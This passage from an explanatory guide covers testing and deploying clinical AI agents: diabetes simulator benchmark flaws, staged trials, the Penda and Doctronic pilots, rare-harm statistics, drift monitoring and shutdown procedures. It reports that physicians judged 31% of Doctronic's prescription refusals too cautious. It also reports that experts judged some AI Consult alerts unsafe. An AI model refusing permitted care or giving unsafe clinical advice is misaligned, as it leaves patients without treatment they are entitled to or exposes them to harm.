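E04's score of 47.4 looks poor, but it still understates the danger. Suppose a patient's glucose stayed at 350 mg/dL for three days. Time in range would be zero, but the patient would earn full marks for avoiding lows and for steadiness:

0.50 × 0 + 0.35 × 100 + 0.15 × 100 = 50

That patient might well develop ketoacidosis, yet the run would score higher than E04. Time in range treats 150 and 350 mg/dL the same because both are above the limit, and the steadiness score penalises high glucose only if it varies.

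The low-glucose score has a similar weakness, because 69 and 40 mg/dL lower it equally. An agent that let glucose stay at 40 for half an hour, about 0.7% of a 72-hour run, would lose roughly two points (1.6 for the low, about 0.35 for the time out of range, and a little for the variation). That is less than Claude's average lead over OpenAPS, even though a person could lose consciousness during such an episode.

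Averaging over many patients also hides poor results for individuals. Claude's average low-glucose score corresponds to roughly 18 minutes below 70 mg/dL in three days, but the girl in F06 spent two and a half hours below that level. An agent could reach an average of 73.5 by scoring 75 on 200 tasks and about 48 on the other 12.

A builder who uses such a benchmark should therefore set requirements that the agent must meet regardless of its average score. For example, the clinic might reject any agent that, in any run, lets glucose fall below 54 mg/dL for more than 15 minutes or leaves it above 250 mg/dL for six hours without checking the infusion site. The builder should report the tasks where the agent does worst in each group, and run those tasks several times.

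### From the simulator to the body

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between DiabetSim and real physiology limits how far their results apply to patients. Part of that gap is behaviour. The simulated patient always complies when the agent calls for a finger-prick test, 15 grams of carbohydrate or a new infusion set, but a real nine-year-old may be asleep, at school or out of test strips. The builder could make the simulated patient ignore a third of requests, or respond after 40 minutes, and measure how much of the benefit remains.

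The scenarios may also be too regular. In F06, the hidden lows on the first two mornings came exactly 24 hours apart, each after a missed breakfast and with the same kind of sensor error. An agent that takes notes will do well if each day resembles the last. A harder version would repeat the pattern twice, then have the girl eat breakfast on the third day, when cutting her insulin in advance could push her glucose too high.

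A score based on glucose alone also misses some harms. It can't detect ketoacidosis, which would have been an urgent concern in E04, and it doesn't count how often the agent wakes the family for a test.

Results can also depend on the equations inside a simulator. The controller by Singh and colleagues kept glucose in range in one simulator but not in a more detailed one. Builders can check for this by running the agent in a second simulator built by another team. This check matters most if they trained the agent in the first simulator or rewrote its instructions many times to improve its score there.

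Li and colleagues plan to simulate individual patients from their glucose and device records, and to check each simulation against records they have held back. The accuracy needed depends on the decision. If one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL and the simulation is typically off by 50 mg/dL two hours after a meal, it can't show whether 3 or 4 units would have been better, though it might still show that 10 would have been dangerous.

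Simulating a person's response to a walking prompt is harder because the simulator has to predict what the person will do, as in Karine and Marlin's test.

A simulator is better for finding faults in an agent than for proving it safe. SweetBench fixes the patient, the events and the random numbers for each task, so a builder can add a rule about missing insulin effects and run the E04 tasks again under the same conditions. The builder should then run the other 206 tasks, because a rule that catches every leak might also make the agent order a new infusion set each time a patient eats a large pizza. Slow digestion can make a working dose look as if it has failed.

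## Trying the agent on people and watching it after release

An agent that asks a family to change the infusion set after every large pizza would soon annoy them, and they might then ignore the request when the set is leaking. Simulated patients don't get annoyed, so the builder has to look for such problems in trials with people. The early trials should give the agent little or no control over treatment, and later ones can give it more if the results are good.

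### Five stages and when to stop

| Stage | What happens | Question it answers | Example of a condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The agent runs on live data, but its decisions only go into a log | Does it cope with real data, and where do clinicians disagree with it? | It misses an emergency that the clinic's staff caught |
| Approval of each action | A clinician accepts or rejects every proposal | Are the proposals good enough to use, and can the reviewers keep up? | Clinicians reject more than 5% of dose changes as unsafe |
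| Small trial with limited autonomy | The agent acts alone, within narrow limits, for a few dozen patients | Do people follow it, and does anything unexpected happen? | One severe event that the agent may have caused |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who gets the agent and who gets usual care | Does it improve health? | An independent board finds clearly more harm with the agent at a planned check |
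| Staged release | The clinic adds patients in steps, such as 100, then 1,000, then 10,000 | Do the results hold for more varied patients, and does rare harm appear? | Severe events in any patient group exceed a preset rate |

The team should write these conditions before each stage begins, because people who have spent a year on an agent may be tempted to excuse a bad result. The conditions also have to allow for events that would have happened anyway. Suppose 2% of a clinic's heart failure patients go into hospital each month without the agent. A three-month trial with 50 patients would have about three admissions even if the agent did no harm. A rule to stop at the first admission would end about 95% of such trials.

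The team could instead stop the trial at eight admissions, a count that only about 1% of trials of a harmless agent would reach. But if the agent doubled the admission rate, only about a quarter of trials would reach eight, so the team also needs a doctor to examine each admission for signs that the agent contributed.

### What shadow mode can miss

In shadow mode, the patient receives her usual care whatever the agent decides. If the agent would have added a furosemide tablet on Tuesday and the nurse did not, Wednesday's weight reflects the nurse's decision. The team can judge the agent's decisions one at a time, but it can't see how a series of them would have turned out.

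Shadow mode can also hide a useful warning from the clinician. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. GPT-4o checks a clinician's notes during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Half the clinicians could see the signals, and the tool ran in shadow mode for the other half. One patient in the shadow-mode group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse, died. The tool had produced several red alerts that called for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician couldn't see them.

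A team should decide before the trial who will review warnings of possible emergencies as they arrive. Acting on these warnings makes the comparison with usual care harder to interpret, but leaving them in a log until the trial ends is hard to justify.

### Randomising each decision

An ordinary randomised trial assigns each person once, to the agent or to usual care, whereas a micro-randomised trial, like the one for HeartSteps, randomises every decision. Gazi and colleagues add that this design can show how a prompt's effect changes over time.

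Suppose 40 people take part for six weeks, and the software decides five times a day whether to prompt each person. That makes 8,400 decisions. Each time, the software first checks whether a prompt would be acceptable, since the person may be driving or ill. If it would be, the software sends one with 50% probability. Either way, it then counts the person's steps over the next half hour. If people average 270 steps after a prompt and 240 without one, a prompt adds 30 steps on average. The team might also find that a prompt adds 60 steps in the first week but only 5 in the sixth, because people have stopped noticing it.

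A builder can use a micro-randomised trial to compare the language model with a fixed rule by randomly assigning which one chooses each prompt. But the trial can't establish that people are healthier a year later. Earlier prompts can also affect later behaviour, so the effect of one prompt may depend on how many came before it.

Randomising a decision is unethical when clinicians have good reason to think that one option is worse for this person at this moment. Nobody should randomise whether someone with a glucose of 55 mg/dL gets sugar, or whether a patient who is breathless at rest gets emergency advice. Whether it is acceptable to randomise the same intervention can also change from day to day. The heart failure patient could take part in a trial of walking prompts on most days, but the software should exclude her when her blood pressure is low and she may be retaining fluid.

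A choice that is harmless once can cause harm when repeated. If software withholds half the reminders for a daily tablet, a patient who depends on them could miss about 15 doses in a month. Drug effects also overlap, so random hourly doses of insulin could add up to an overdose, and nobody could tell which dose had caused low blood sugar. For most drug decisions, the team should randomly assign consenting patients to one of two treatment plans that clinicians consider acceptable.

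### An insulin assistant and a Kenyan safety net

Two systems provide the closest evidence on people, although neither gave a language model control of treatment. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that adjusted insulin at home. Korom and colleagues first studied the other system, Penda's AI Consult, and the randomised trial *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* later tested it.

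| | Insulin assistant | AI Consult, first study | AI Consult, randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32 adults with type 2 diabetes, for 8 weeks | Nearly 40,000 visits to 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians, followed for 14 days |
| Comparator | Usual care with an online log | Clinicians who couldn't see the tool | Clinicians without the tool |
| Main result | 81% reached their glucose goal, against 25% | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference in treatment failure |
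| Adverse events | No severe highs or lows; 11 milder lows, against 10 | 12 safety reports, including one death in each group; none traced to the tool's advice | 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths; none traced to the tool |
| Final decision | A clinician chose the dosing rules, and software applied them | Clinician | Clinician |

The insulin assistant ran on an Amazon smart speaker. Each day, patients told it their fasting glucose and recent insulin doses, and it replied with the next dose. It contained no language model and followed fixed rules for changing the dose. The patient's clinician had set those rules, the starting dose and the target range. Patients using the assistant reached a suitable dose in a median of 15 days. In the usual-care group, fewer than half had reached one by the end of the 56-day study.

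Nayak and colleagues attribute the result mainly to patients following the protocol and to frequent adjustments, which averaged 7.3 per person with the assistant and 1.6 without it. A nurse who phoned every day might have done as well. The trial measured adherence from the patients' own logs (83% with the assistant, 50% without), so some of that difference may come from people who took their insulin but forgot to record it.

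*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, by the consultancy Innolitics, traces UpDoc, the cleared insulin tool with a language-model interface, back to this trial. UpDoc itself reached the market with less clinical evidence. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists "Not applicable" under clinical studies. The agency based its clearance on UpDoc's similarity to an earlier insulin device, software documents, and usability tests.

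In Kenya, independent physicians who read the clinicians' notes for the first study found fewer errors when the clinicians had the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

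The patient who died in the group with the tool was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced red alerts that recommended oxygen, but in those first weeks the software didn't display alerts reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda's engineers discovered only in live use that simultaneous requests were slowing the replies, and they cut the average wait to under three seconds.

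The later trial randomised clinicians, so each one either always had the tool or never did. The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimated odds of failure were lower with it (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The notes were better with the tool, but about 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement.

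Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red-alert messages and judged 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases and partly in 573. An agent acting alone would have no clinician to reject such messages, so the trial's good safety record applies to the model and clinician together.

### Coaches and dosing tools that use body data

Language-model coaches that use wearable data have had shorter and smaller tests. *Uncertainty-aware federated temporal learning with explainable LLM-based coaching* describes HealthGuru, which combines a language model with a learning algorithm to give sleep advice from Oura ring data. An eight-week study reported better sleep. Such advice can do little harm, so the result is weak evidence about agents that choose drug doses.

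Other projects are at an earlier stage. *A Beginner's Guide to Applying Large Language Models in Behavioral Interventions* (Shah, Buis and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-4o coach for people with systemic sclerosis, a disease that hardens the skin and can damage organs. The coach's instructions forbid medical advice. The team reports pilot work but no completed trial of whether the coach helps. *MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of an activity assistant that uses a language model and reinforcement learning.

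Reviews of related fields report similar findings. *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* covers diabetes, obesity, hypertension and heart disease. Many of the studies it lists tested software on simulated patients or prepared questions. Its randomised trials include two in obesity, with 97 and 43 people. *Empowering rural physicians through an AI-assisted intervention for deprescribing in older adults* notes that most work on agents for managing medication is either small and exploratory or based on past records.

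Dosing software without a language model has stronger results. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Algorithm That Recommends Insulin Dose Adjustments Shows Promise* (2026) reports on a University of Virginia trial in people with type 2 diabetes. Weekly dose advice from an algorithm raised time in range from 54.1% to 75.3%, while time in range rose from 50.2% to 55.3% among people who monitored themselves.

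People may not follow the agent's advice. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of an adaptive dose calculator in 33 people with type 1 diabetes. They accepted 78.7% of its mealtime doses, compared with 93.5% of an ordinary calculator's, and their glucose control was no better with the adaptive one. A builder should therefore record the doses people take as well as those the agent recommends.

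As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have let a language-model agent choose and carry out drug treatment from wearable data without human approval. The hospital trials planned under ADVOCATE could be the first.

### How little a small trial says about rare harm

Suppose a trial covers 1,000 patient-months, for example 250 people for four months each, and nobody has a severe event. The true rate could still be well above zero. The 3/*n* rule used earlier for an agent's decisions also applies to *n* independent patient-months. If the chance of a severe event in each is *p*, the chance of none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the upper 95% bound is the value of *p* that would make such a clean result only 5% likely:

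(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Patient-months without a severe event | Upper 95% bound | Severe events a month among a million users at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 per 10,000 | 100 |

The first row roughly matches the size of the group that used the insulin assistant (16 people for eight weeks). The assistant may be very safe, but the trial was far too small to show it.

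A trial of 30,000 patient-months could follow 2,500 people for a year. If one severe event occurs, the trial needs about 47,000 patient-months to show a rate below 1 per 10,000 patient-months.

The number of people in a trial also matters. Suppose an agent is dangerous only for the 1% of patients whose cases it misreads. A trial that follows 83 people for a year collects about 1,000 patient-months, but has only a 57% chance of including at least one of those patients. A trial that follows 1,000 people for a month would almost certainly include some, but would miss harm that takes longer to develop, such as slow kidney damage.

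These calculations also assume that severe events would not occur without the agent. If they would, the team needs a comparison group and many more patients. Suppose severe lows normally occur in 10 of every 1,000 patient-months and the agent raises this to 12. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 43,000 patient-months in each group. The paper on the Kenyan trial cites an estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Few developers will run a trial that large before release, so much of the evidence on rare harm will have to come from monitoring afterwards.

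### Utah's staged release

Utah is already trying a staged release with Doctronic's software, which renews existing prescriptions and uses no wearable data. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot covers 191 common drugs and excludes injections. Physicians review every decision in the first phase. The company then plans to have them check 10% of cases, and later a random sample.

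Accounts differ on the threshold for moving to the next stage. Fortune (2026) reports that a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each medication category. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes live review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000. Under either version, 250 decisions without a serious error would put an upper bound of 3/250, or 1.2%, on the serious-error rate. When reviewers check only 10% of renewals, they would probably miss a single bad one, but they would have an 88% chance of catching a mistake at least once if it occurred 20 times.

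In the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. Doctronic reports that at least one of the two physicians approved in 97% of cases. The 91% figure is the better measure, because counting a second opinion can only raise the approval rate. Physicians thought 31% of the software's refusals were too cautious.

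One of Doctronic's founders said the company could adjust the software to approve more. If it does, the five-month results will describe the old settings, so physicians should again review every case of the affected kinds.

The company's own physicians supplied these figures, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation. Slides from the State of Utah also show that one drug is no longer on the list. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it started. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October the state also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI.

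### What to log and which rates to track

After release, a reviewer should be able to reconstruct any decision. Ghosh and colleagues recommend replaying a logged situation to confirm that the software produces the same decision. This works for the data checks and the safety layer, but a language model may answer differently each time, so the log has to keep its original output. For each decision, the log needs:

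- the readings as the agent received them, with their times and quality labels
- the full text given to the model, including its notes on the patient, and the model's version and settings
- the model's output and the result of every tool it used
- what the safety layer and any clinician decided
- what the device delivered or the patient reported doing
- what happened to the patient afterwards, including care at other hospitals

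The clinic can use the log to calculate the number of severe events per 1,000 patient-months, the share of proposals that the safety layer blocks, the share that clinicians reject, and the time patients spend on fallback rules. The rejection rate may fall because the agent has improved or because clinicians have stopped checking its proposals.

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first this was 35% to 40%, whether or not clinicians could see the alerts, so the tool was changing very little. After Penda fixed the software, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with colleagues, the share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not. Penda could tell that the fall was not a general trend because it ran the tool in shadow mode for the second group.

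The clinic should calculate each rate separately by age, sex, skin tone, language, kidney function and type of device. Suppose the agent proposes an unsafe dose for 8% of the 500 patients with poor kidney function and for 1.7% of the other 9,500. The overall rate is about 2%, which hides the much higher rate in the smaller group. Small groups need longer monitoring periods or data from several clinics, because a single event can double their rate.

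A clinic also shouldn't assume that patients who don't seek further care were treated well. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients sought further care elsewhere after a clinician gave them an inappropriate drug, compared with 12.3% of those given only appropriate drugs. Some patients had probably expected a drug and were content once they had one.

### Detecting drift

An agent that was safe at release can become unsafe as its patients, sensors or model change, a process called drift. A clinic can look for it by checking whether a rate has moved further than chance would explain. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 decisions a week and normally escalates 3% of them, or 60. The standard deviation is:

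√(2,000 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 7.6

Three standard deviations either side of the mean gives a range of about 37 to 83 escalations a week, so a week with 95 needs an explanation. An unchanged agent's count would fall outside this range in roughly one week in 370. A clinic that tracks 100 rates would therefore get a false alarm about once a month, which is manageable.

A slow change can stay inside the range for a long time. If escalations rose by one a week, they would take more than five months to pass 83, so the clinic should also compare each month with the first months after release.

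To find the cause, the clinic can give the agent the same 200 test cases every week. If its answers have changed, someone has probably altered the model or its instructions. If they haven't, the cause is more likely to be a watch update, new kinds of patients or a heatwave that has dehydrated people on diuretics.

The people who use a system sometimes change their behavior. Over Penda's study, the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts. Korom and colleagues believe these clinicians learned to avoid mistakes, but part of the drop may have come from learning to write notes that pass the check.

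### When a new version needs fresh tests

Korom and colleagues point out that AI Consult can easily run on a different model. But the later trial's results come from the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and according to the trial report, performance depends on the version. How much testing a team has to repeat depends on what has changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Wording of a fixed reminder | A clinician reads the new text, and a few patients explain what they think it means |
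| Instructions to the model, or the summary it receives | All test cases, with many runs of the dangerous ones |
| New model version | Test cases, simulator and fault tests, then shadow mode and a period of approval |
| New sensor or sensor software | Comparison with a second device, and new baselines for each patient |
| New action or new group of patients | All stages, starting with shadow mode |

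UpDoc's clearance includes a pre-approved plan for later changes, including new insulin products, other languages and a different maximum dose. Every change must pass all the automated tests, make no errors in converting units and leave the dosing rules deterministic, so that the same data always give the same dose. The FDA's summary does not list replacing the language model as one of the allowed changes. A 100% pass rate is a sensible standard for fixed code, but a language model might pass a test once and fail it on the next run, so a builder needs to run each test repeatedly and set a limit on failures.

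A clinic can compare two versions of the agent by running the new one in shadow mode while the old one stays in use. If they agree on 960 of 1,000 decisions, clinicians can concentrate on reviewing the other 40, without knowing which version made each decision. They should also review a sample of the 960, since the versions may share a fault.

### Reporting incidents and switching the agent off

At Penda, any staff member can file a safety report, even for a mistake that harmed nobody. Reviewers then ask whether the tool caused the harm, failed to prevent it, or gave a warning that nobody acted on. In three of the seven reports from the group with the tool, clinicians hadn't seen or followed its warnings. In three others, the tool hadn't suggested a safer choice, and in the seventh, the clinician's notes lacked the necessary information.

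A clinic with a health agent should accept reports from patients and relatives as well, because they may be the only ones who know about a missed message. It should send each serious case to the developer, who may spot the same fault at other clinics. In the US, manufacturers of regulated devices generally have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. That rule doesn't apply to most general chatbots and wellness products.

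The clinic also has to decide who can stop the agent. In Utah, the medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had begun. In April 2026 the board called for an immediate suspension, but the state refused. Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. The state's AI office receives monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot. Full physician review made the refusal defensible, but that argument would no longer apply once physicians checked only a tenth of the cases.

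In a clinic, any nurse should be able to stop the agent for one patient, and the duty doctor should be able to stop one type of action, such as dose increases, for all patients. The developer needs a way to stop a faulty version at all clinics at once. None of them should need permission to do this, but restarting the agent should require a review. Stopping the agent must also start the fallback rules, so that a patient with an insulin pump still receives background insulin.

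The team should practise the shutdown and time it. If an agent makes one decision an hour for each of 10,000 patients and it takes six hours to reach the only engineer with the password, the agent will make 60,000 decisions in the meantime.
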